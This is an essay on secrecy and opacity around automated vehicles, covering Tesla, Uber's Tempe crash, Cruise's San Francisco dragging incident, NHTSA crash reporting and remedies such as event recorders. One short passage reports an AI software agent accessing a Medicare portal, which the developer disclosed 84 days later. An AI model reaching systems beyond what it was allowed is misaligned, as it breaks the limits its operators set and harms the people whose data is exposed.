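People who lack the facts about a machine make up theories about it from experience. Yehuda Perry and Tawfiq Ammari of Rutgers University studied these informal explanations, which they call folk theories, in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*. They interviewed 16 American car owners who had each owned and driven a car with driver assistance for at least six months. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The systems were at Level 2 or 3 on the industry's scale. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car also makes some judgements about its surroundings, but the driver must take over when alerted.

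The drivers had worked out theories about how their cars behaved. One had seen his Tesla swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another concluded that his would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones. A third, who had crossed Montana and North Dakota, believed that the system needed other traffic to stay calibrated and stopped working on empty roads. Some of these theories led to sensible precautions, such as not using Autopilot near a boardwalk full of tourists, but none of the drivers had a good way to check them. A driver who decides from one lucky escape that his car avoids deer may be slower to brake for the next one.

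No participant knew whether other drivers had experienced the same failures in the same circumstances, although Tesla could presumably see patterns across its whole fleet. Only one participant described using the button that sends a recording to Tesla's engineers. He pressed it repeatedly on the gravel road to his house, heard nothing back, and eventually noticed that the car handled the road better. He couldn't tell whether his recordings had contributed to the improvement.

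One driver's experience shows that more warnings would not have solved everything. After a crash, she read in the news that Tesla had blamed a driver for choosing the shortest following distance. She used that setting herself, because on her local roads other drivers cut into any larger gap. She needed to know how the danger of following closely compares with the danger of being cut off, and Tesla's data would have been a better basis for that comparison than her own commute.

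The study had only 16 participants, 13 men and 3 women. Twelve of them drove Teslas, and the researchers recruited partly through social media, so the study can't show how common any of these beliefs is. Perry and Ammari also did not test whether the theories were true or whether they led to crashes. Most participants had a version that Tesla labelled "beta", and later updates may have fixed some of the faults. The study is still good evidence that owners can pay close attention for months and not know what their cars will do, and a pedestrian who sees a robotaxi for four seconds is unlikely to know more.

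### Who learned from the 2016 Tesla crash?

Joshua Brown, the driver who died in Florida in 2016, seems to have misjudged his car in this way. Stilgoe describes what investigators learned from the car's data. Autopilot was on for 37 and a half minutes of Brown's 40-minute journey, and his hands were off the wheel for about 37. He touched it eight times in response to warnings. A white truck then crossed the road ahead, and neither he nor the car braked, though the NTSB calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen it.

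NHTSA noted that the car's emergency braking was designed for rear-end collisions and could not be expected to handle a vehicle crossing its path. People in the industry already knew about this limit. The NTSB also criticised Autopilot's design for letting Brown ignore the road for so long, and one of its staff said that Tesla had done little to keep drivers from using it on unsuitable roads. The crash exposed a poorly understood limit and a questionable deployment decision, both of which Tesla could have discussed publicly beforehand.

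Tesla learned from the crash. It made drivers touch the wheel more often, locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored the warnings, and gave more weight to radar, which is better than a camera at detecting a white truck against a bright sky. It sent these changes to every car as a software update. Stilgoe calls this learning "highly privatized". Tesla gathered experience from its customers' cars and used it to improve its own fleet, while other manufacturers and the authorities depended on what it chose to release. He contrasts this with aviation, where regulators require flight recorders and investigators share what they find. The NTSB's staff similarly said that car manufacturers need not each learn the same lessons independently.

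Technical opacity limits how much one company could teach another. If Tesla retrains a network to detect white trucks, the new parameters won't help a competitor with different cameras and a different network. But companies can easily share the situations their networks got wrong. Any developer can test its own system on a pale truck crossing a sunny road, or a stopped school bus that other traffic is passing, without knowing why another network failed. If a company keeps such cases private, its competitors are left to discover them on public roads.

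*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021), an essay on what AI governance could learn from air accident investigators, reports that Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations federal investigators made after the crash. Stilgoe's account is several years old and concerns one unusually combative company, so it would be unfair to apply it to the whole industry today.

The argument after the crash shows why outsiders struggle to contest a risk that a company has accepted. Tesla announced the death on 30 June 2016, almost eight weeks after it happened, having sold $1.46 billion of shares in the meantime. When the editor of *Fortune* argued that investors should have been told, Musk replied that Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives a year if everyone had it, and told him to "do the bloody math". Consumer Reports called on Tesla to suspend Autopilot, and Tesla answered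 that it based its decisions on "real-world data, not speculation by media".

But Tesla held the data, so its critics could do little but speculate. Stilgoe also objects to the idea that arithmetic could settle the matter. People reasonably care whether a risk is new, whether they can control it, and whether it could cause many deaths at once, as they do with air travel. A cyclist might accept Musk's comparison of totals and still object to being included, without her agreement, in a public test of beta software. She would struggle to make either argument without knowing what the company expected to happen to people like her.

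### What companies have to report

The main American source of public data on these crashes is an order that NHTSA first issued on 29 June 2021. The agency has amended it several times, starting with a version that took effect that August (NHTSA, 2021). NHTSA issued the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. It applies to named manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance.

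A company must report a serious crash within five days of receiving notice of it, and must report other crashes of automated vehicles monthly. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists deaths, trips to hospital and airbag deployments among the things that make a crash reportable, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second rule is sensible because crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact would otherwise be missing from the figures, a possibility that worried one of Perry and Ammari's participants.

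Companies may claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report to NHTSA: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the description of what happened. NHTSA still sees what companies withhold from the public. Independent researchers would want these parts most. They need the software version to judge an update, and without the description they may know that a robotaxi hit a cyclist but not which of them turned across the other's path.

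Reuters reported in late 2024 that the incoming administration might drop the crash-reporting requirement. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep it, but complained that the 2025 version exempts some crashes that companies previously had to report and does little about underreporting. Underreporting is probably worst for privately owned cars, because the maker of a car with driver assistance may never hear that its owner crashed. A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet and will learn of almost any crash. NHTSA says the amendments reduce the burden on companies and collect useful information more efficiently.

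The order's immediate future depends on the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal data collection. In 2026, NHTSA asked the office for a three-year extension, and the public could comment on the request until 25 June.

Even if companies complied fully and redacted nothing, the order would leave out much of what outsiders need. It covers only crashes, so companies need not report a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone or blocks a fire engine for six minutes. They also need not report how often remote staff intervened on trips that ended safely.

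Regulators who rely on such reports tend to act after a problem is already widely known. By 2023, San Francisco's firefighters were filing reports about robotaxis getting in their way. Texas tightened its rules to require licences and emergency response plans only in 2026, after similar incidents, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A federal bill to set national standards for the same problem followed in July, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports. Secrecy can't fully explain the delay, because the firefighters' complaints were public for most of that time. The National Academies point out that NHTSA also tends to get involved late, near the end of a safety system's design, whereas aviation authorities usually work with the developer from early on.

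The delay can be longer when software causes no visible damage. An OpenAI software agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A hearing followed on 6 October. OpenAI did not know about the access for at least the first six weeks, so a strict reporting deadline could have removed only the last 10 to 40 days of the delay. Shortening the rest would have required better monitoring.

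### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

Security is a strong reason to withhold some facts. An attacker who knew exactly how a car authenticates its remote staff would have a better chance of impersonating them, and Aurora had good reason to keep its cybersecurity details out of a public letter. Publishing exact braking thresholds might also help pranksters stop traffic, although they can already do that by stepping into the road. But the number of remote sessions per thousand miles seems unlikely to help anyone break into a truck. Aurora offered to brief the senator's staff privately on sensitive matters, so a company can evidently share some information with government without revealing it to attackers.

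Competition is a harder case because disclosure can harm companies. A developer may drive millions of miles to discover a rare failure, and if it must publish what it finds, its rivals benefit without doing the same work. Some developers might then spend less on looking for failures. This is a good reason to protect training data and methods, but a weaker reason to hide how often vehicles get remote assistance. Competitors could learn from that figure how well a system works, but not how to build one. Waymo already voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and crash rates, which also reveal a lot about how mature its technology is.

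Developers of general-purpose AI provide a rough test of whether competition makes secrecy unavoidable. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The scores measure disclosure rather than safety. The average in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed some of the questions. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may reward openness more than the public does, so not every developer could necessarily do the same.

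Companies also worry that people will misuse the figures. May Mobility argued in its reply to Markey that its rate of remote sessions changes constantly as the technology improves, and that without a standard definition the companies' numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. This concern has some merit. According to etn.se, Waymo's cars usually solve the problem themselves before the remote assistant answers, so a count of requests would exaggerate how much they depend on people. A cautious car that often asks for help might look worse than a reckless one that never does. If newspapers ranked companies by the number, managers would have a reason to make their cars ask for help less often, which could be dangerous.

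Markey had partly anticipated this in his question. He asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the proportion in which a human's input changed the car's plan. Together, those figures would distinguish requests that made no difference from real dependence on human help much better than a single count would. Even if every company defined a session differently, outsiders could track one company's figure from year to year and ask for an explanation if it doubled.

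Personal data also needs protection, since crash recordings can show passengers, injured people and passersby. A company can remove names and faces from a crash description and still report what the car did. The redaction rule allows the company to withhold the whole description to protect business information, not personal data.

Confidential reporting to a regulator would meet most of these objections. But it would not by itself give the cyclist any say in the risk she bears, and she would have to trust the regulator to object on her behalf. The regulator would also have to decide which remote assistance practices to object to, because there is no federal standard for how quickly remote staff must respond, what licence they must hold or how many cars each may look after. For now, each company sets its own rules.

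## Two self-driving accidents and what was hidden from whom

Outsiders can now read in some detail who knew what, and when, about two self-driving accidents. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path, then dragged her along the street. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

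### Tempe, second by second

Herzberg was crossing N. Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., where there were street lights but no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. One employee sat at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's logs.

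| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Labelled her "other", an unknown object, and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Labelled her a vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicted that this vehicle would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
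| 2.6 | 44.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicted that this bicycle would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Labelled her a bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
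| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never recognized that she was crossing the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, its prediction of where an object was going depended on the object's label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, but it assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, which it would otherwise have used to predict a path, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared.

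The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's observed movement that she would cross, but only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. Someone watching from the pavement could have seen that something was moving steadily from the left side of the road to the right, even without knowing what it was.

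At 1.2 seconds the software could no longer steer around her. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The one-second delay applied to every emergency, and Uber expected the operator to take over during it. After that second, the car would brake as hard as those two limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. If it couldn't, the car would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

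### How much difference the braking rules made

As a simplified illustration of the effect of braking one second earlier, suppose the car is travelling at 39 mph (17.43 metres per second) and immediately brakes at the full 7 metres per second squared. The car is 20.92 metres from Herzberg at 1.2 seconds before impact and 3.49 metres away at 0.2 seconds. If a car starts at speed u and brakes at rate a over a distance d, its final speed is √(u² − 2ad).

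- Braking from 1.2 seconds: √(17.43² − 2 × 7 × 20.92) ≈ 3.3 metres per second, about 7 mph.
- Braking from 0.2 seconds: √(17.43² − 2 × 7 × 3.49) ≈ 16 metres per second, about 36 mph.

These figures make the delay look like the difference between a bad bruise and a death because they use the car's speed at impact, 39 mph, rather than its speed when the software recognised the emergency, 43.2 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then a little over 22 metres away, and immediate full braking would still have left it doing almost 8 metres per second, or about 17 mph, at impact.

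The illustration also assumes that the car brakes at full force immediately, which Uber's second limit prevented. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had only 1.2. If the software had started braking immediately but kept to that limit, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 15 metres per second, or 34 mph. Removing the delay alone might therefore have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 10 metres per second.

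Braking would also have given Herzberg more time. Macrae cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. Immediate full braking from the recorded speed would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, enough time to walk about 2 feet at an ordinary pace. The two distances are too close for a rough calculation to settle whether the car would have missed her.

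The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies explained to the NTSB that both sets of radar used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

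Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed sensors that worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard car of the same model on a closed track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. By the time Uber returned to public roads, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. So the two systems did conflict, but engineers could solve the problem fairly quickly once somebody decided it mattered.

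### What the safety driver could not see

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that she spent about a third of her time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

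Many people first judged the operator by a dashcam video that Tempe police released three days after the crash. In the video, Herzberg appears out of the darkness about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her sooner. Investigators who went to the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better. A police officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The first evidence the public saw was therefore misleading in the operator's favour.

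However, the operator also lacked information that the car had. A tablet beside her showed the route and the car's progress along it. While the software repeatedly relabelled Herzberg, the tablet did not prompt the operator and she heard no warning. When the software detected an emergency and withheld braking, it did not alert her, even though Uber expected her to brake instead. Macrae calls this pattern "invisible automation".

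An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late. The operator looked up about a second before impact and only turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Volvo's disabled system would have been more useful, because in the simulation it sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. At that speed, the car needed about 22 metres to stop under the hardest braking the road allowed. To stop in time, she would have had about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand and brake. That is very little time for someone watching a phone, but even a slower reaction would have slowed the car a lot.

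Her inattention was foreseeable. Research on automation has consistently found that people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and get worse as the machines get better. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Uber had some evidence of its own. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from inside the cars unless somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of this operator, who had driven the route 73 times.

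### Who knew about each cause?

The two-question test for telling technical from social opacity can be applied to each cause as things stood the day before the crash.

| Cause | Who knew, or could have found out | Kind of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| The labels kept changing | Engineers could see the changes in the logs, but perhaps not the reason | Partly technical |
| Each new label erased the earlier positions | Uber's engineers | Social |
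| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal | Uber's engineers | Social |
| A delay and two limits restrained the brakes | Uber's engineers | Social |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Uber and Volvo | Social |
| One operator did the work of two | Uber's managers and operators | Social |
| Operators used their phones | Uber, from its own recordings | Social |
| Uber had no safety plan or safety division | Uber's managers | Social |
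| Arizona did not review test plans | Anyone who read the governor's order | Open |

Only the first row involves technical opacity, and how much is uncertain. The NTSB records every change of label but doesn't explain what in the sensor data caused it. Its reports also give slightly different accounts of why the system didn't label Herzberg a pedestrian. In places they attribute this to her being away from a crosswalk, which would make the failure at least partly a consequence of the design. Elsewhere the final report treats the labelling problem as an expected limitation of software under development, since identifying objects is hard for any such system. If the first account is right, engineers could have explained most of the failure by reading their own design.

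The missing goal for pedestrians is odd because other people at Uber had prepared for this hazard. In training, operators practised with motorised dummy pedestrians and learned to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks. They told investigators that they met such people routinely, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. So the company knew that people cross away from crosswalks, yet it tested software that made no allowance for this.

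A passer-by could have counted the people in a test car, but would have had no reason to think the number mattered. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers, whereas Uber had gone down to one. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made it easier to note unusual events, so one person could take notes and watch the road. The change also let Uber put more cars on the road. It seems reasonable on its face, but it removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard and whose presence would have made it awkward for the driver to watch television.

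Several of Uber's other decisions also seem reasonable individually. Delaying the brakes reduced false alarms, and switching off Volvo's system avoided confusion between radars. Together, they meant that a pedestrian's life could depend entirely on whether one unsupervised employee was looking up. Understanding this risk required no knowledge of neural networks, but nobody outside Uber had the facts needed to identify it. Inside the company, putting those facts together was nobody's full-time job. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, handled those duties as well as his own.

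Arizona did not require companies to submit anything if they tested with a person in the car, and the federal government only invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had done so, while 62 held California testing permits. Macrae cites reports that Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked Uber's licences. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash, along with Uber's poor safety culture and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

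### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae wanted to know what the crash could teach people who build other autonomous systems. He gathered 48 public reports on it: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, 7 published by Uber or by reviewers it commissioned, and 23 by journalists. He labelled every relevant factor in each report, then grouped the labels into broader patterns until they covered everything he found. He sorted these patterns under five headings.

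Structural risks come from how the parts of a system depend on one another. Organisational risks come from supervision, staffing and management. Technological risks come from what the machinery can and can't do. Epistemic risks come from missing, wrong or outdated knowledge of the system. Cultural risks come from what an organisation values and what its staff feel able to say.

Most of what the official timeline leaves out falls under the last two headings. In one near miss before the crash, a test car drove on the pavement, and in another, a car nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane. According to press reports, nobody reviewed these events for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them. Engineers and operators had no authority to stop the testing if they thought the cars were unsafe. In November 2017, managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per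 ride, and a few days later Uber removed some of the car's emergency manoeuvres to make the ride smoother. Uber reportedly also aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018.

This is much more troubling than a one-second delay described as a precaution against false alarms, and if accurate, it changes how one reads that explanation. But it is the weakest part of the evidence because it rests largely on what company sources told journalists, and Macrae qualifies it with "reportedly". He also calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single case and some of the public reporting on that case is disputed.

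Another problem is that he studied only one company, which had a fatal crash. Ambitious deadlines and staff who hesitate to speak up may have been just as common at developers whose cars killed nobody, so we cannot tell from one case which of the five sources made the difference. The headings also overlap. The braking delay appears as a structural problem because it let a small disruption grow, as an organisational one because no one told the operator, and as a technological one because it made the car slower to respond. The framework is therefore useful as a list of places to look for causes, but not for counting or ranking them. Still, strikingly few of the patterns require a network that nobody can explain.

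### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with the Tempe crash and asks who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

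Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left. The operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's management and design, but it also said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

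When Elish wrote, nobody knew whether the Uber operator would face charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. She was the only person convicted, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

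The distribution of blame is what Elish's concept would lead us to expect, but the operator fits its definition less well than the staff at Three Mile Island do. They were trying to do their jobs and acted on misleading instruments, while she had working brakes, a clear view and enough time but was not looking at the road. It seems wrong to call her merely a scapegoat. The concept does explain how her failure could become the whole story. She was the only person in the car, and a video showed her looking down, whereas the people who had arranged for everything to depend on her were harder to identify and had each made only part of the arrangement. Social opacity helps create moral crumple zones because people can't blame decisions they don't know about.

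The NTSB's report devotes far more space to Uber's decisions than to the operator's phone, but its formal statement of probable cause begins with the operator and lists Uber's failings as contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its report as evidence in lawsuits. A newspaper that prints only the first sentence of the finding will still leave its readers thinking the operator was to blame.

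### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise had won permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours less than two months before its accident. On the evening of the accident, a woman was crossing Market Street at Fifth Street against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her at roughly 19 mph.

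The Cruise car stopped, then began a manoeuvre meant to take it out of the way of traffic after a collision. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, investigated why this happened and found that the software had registered a collision but misread it as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over. The software had also lost track of the woman. Her legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify them as part of a person or keep tracking them.

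Some of this may well have been technically opaque. The engineers could see from the logs that the software had lost track of the woman, but not necessarily why it had failed to recognise a pair of legs in its camera's view. But people had decided what the car should do after a collision, and Cruise's rule allowed it to drive on without establishing where the person was. A human driver who has just hit someone and can't see where she went will normally stay put and get out to look. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one.

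### What Cruise told its regulators

By the following morning, Cruise had video of the whole event. Its employees then met or spoke with officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. They described the first collision, for which the other driver was mostly to blame, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's statements to the press also left it out, and the video it showed journalists ended before the car started moving again.

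Cruise and the DMV disagreed about what officials had seen. The DMV said the footage Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging later from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had played the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country.

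The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024. It found that in several of the meetings employees had intended to play the full video and rely on it to show what happened, but that poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, or at all. Nobody from Cruise then told the officials about it, although more than 100 employees already knew. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

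Cruise paid for this report, which is a reason for caution about its most favourable conclusion. But much of the report is damning, and a firm trying to protect its client would be unlikely to have disclosed how many employees knew. The conclusion about intent also has to be weighed against Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, which omitted the dragging too. A bad internet connection can't explain that omission. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

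| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the accident |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years | A false report |

The fines add up to a little over $2.1 million, and all of them were for what Cruise had said or failed to say, not for dragging a woman along the street. Cruise had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars every quarter, so the suspension was much more serious than the fines. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

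It is uncertain whether honesty would have saved Cruise. The DMV also had doubts about the cars themselves and might have suspended them even after an honest account. A human driver had started the accident, but it would have looked very different to other regulators once they heard what the robotaxi did next, and they might have been harsher too. This was presumably part of why Cruise was tempted to withhold that information.

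### What would an explanation have changed?

Suppose both companies had been able to see exactly how their networks worked. At Uber, an explanation of the changing labels could have helped before the crash. If engineers had discovered that a person pushing a bicycle produced a confusing mixture of signals, they could have collected more examples of this and perhaps looked for other combinations with the same effect, such as someone pushing a pram or a wheelchair.

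But Uber could have prevented this crash without such an explanation. If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label, it would have had several seconds of evidence that something was moving across the road towards the car's lane. Uber made this design change afterwards and added a rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber found that the car would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on the one case its engineers had every reason to get right. The new version also contained other changes, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

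An explanation of the network would not have revealed that Volvo's automatic braking was off, that the car no longer had a second operator, or that supervisors seldom watched the recordings. It would not have helped the operator during the drive either, because she was looking at her phone and would not have read why the label had changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle".

At Cruise, an explanation of the software might have revealed in advance that it could lose track of a person lying against the car. Engineers could then have corrected the fault before anyone was hurt. Even without knowing about the fault, they could have guarded against it by making the car stay where it was after any collision with a person until somebody had checked. After the accident, an explanation would have been of some use to Exponent but not to the DMV. More than 100 people could have told DMV officials what they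 needed to know, which was that the car had driven on with a woman under it. The officials did not need to know why a network had missed her legs.

The accidents differ most importantly in when information was withheld from outsiders. Uber's hidden decisions came before the crash, and Herzberg bore the risk without any chance to object. Afterwards Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data, and an independent investigator published the account. Cruise's most serious concealment came after its accident, when the company knew what had happened and regulators were deciding whether its other cars should stay on the road. For three weeks those cars kept driving around San Francisco with the same rule about pulling over.

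The contrast is imperfect, because Cruise's rule was also a hidden decision made before the accident, and some of what Macrae learned about Uber's culture came from leaks to journalists. Still, the two cases call for different questions. Someone worried about another accident like the one in Tempe would want to know, before a test car goes on the road, what happens if its operator looks away for five seconds. In San Francisco on 3 October 2023, the question was what the car did after it first stopped.

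## Which remedy reduces which kind of opacity

The right remedy depends on what someone needs to know and who that person is. A regulator could have learned from Uber's design documents and staff rotas what would happen if the operator looked away, and Cruise's full video showed what its car did after it first stopped. Neither question required a tool for interpreting neural networks.

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for British public bodies, distinguishes transparency about how people design and use a system from transparency about its outcomes. Documents, audits and registers mostly make the design and use more transparent, while explanation tools are meant to do the same for the outcomes.

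### Explanation tools and simpler models

Explanation tools are most useful to engineers, who can follow up a clue from a saliency map with further tests, but they cannot show that a network is free of faults. They may leave other people worse off. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. A robotaxi passenger who sees outlines around pedestrians on the car's screen may conclude that the car has detected everyone, but a pedestrian it missed would have no outline.

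A simpler model reduces technical opacity for anyone who is allowed to read it. Nobody has a readable model that recognises cyclists well, but a company can write readable rules for other aspects of the car's behaviour, such as what it does after a collision. The public benefits only if someone outside the company sees those rules, as Uber's one-second braking delay showed.

### Event recorders

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern ones log more than 1,000 measurements. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its motors, how the motors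 actually move, and what the robot decides, ideally with reasons. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The size of a recorder's memory therefore matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) says that a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would have covered the Tempe crash from the first radar detection to the impact, but not how the same software had behaved on earlier trips along that road. In San Francisco, a recorder that stopped at the first impact would have missed the dragging.

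The 2022 draft makes recording the robot's decisions and reasons optional. Each operational record must contain little more than the time, its own size and a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data. Some flexibility makes sense, since robots have different sensors and this was a first version for comment. But a recorder could apparently comply with the draft and store nothing useful to an investigator, so a city that asks only for a compliant recorder may get little useful information.

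Requiring systems to log their reasons would work better for written rules than for neural networks. Uber's software could have recorded that it had detected an emergency and was waiting one second. When a label changed, it could also have recorded the scores for "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", which would show how close the decision was but not what in the image caused it. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple recorders in driverless cars for showing investigators what went wrong but not why. The Tempe logs were more informative, largely because much of the explanation lay in rules that people had written.

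A recorder ensures that data are kept, but it doesn't give outsiders access to them. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, want companies to publish anonymised records of accidents and near misses. This goes further than aviation, where companies disclose individual incidents voluntarily and the public sees only analyses of the combined data. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that the group expects insurers, courts and customers to push companies towards these practices, and does not call for government mandates. That seems optimistic about publication, because an insurer has good reasons to demand a company's data before setting a price but no reason to share them with the public.

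### Documents, outside reviewers and registers

Technical documentation, usually written for a regulator, describes how developers built, trained and tested a system. A safety case adds the argument that the evidence is good enough. If Uber had documented its design for an outside reviewer, the reviewer would have learned that Volvo's emergency braking was off. In a safety case, Uber would also have had to argue that one employee watching the road was an adequate substitute, and the reviewer could have asked for evidence that employees did watch it.

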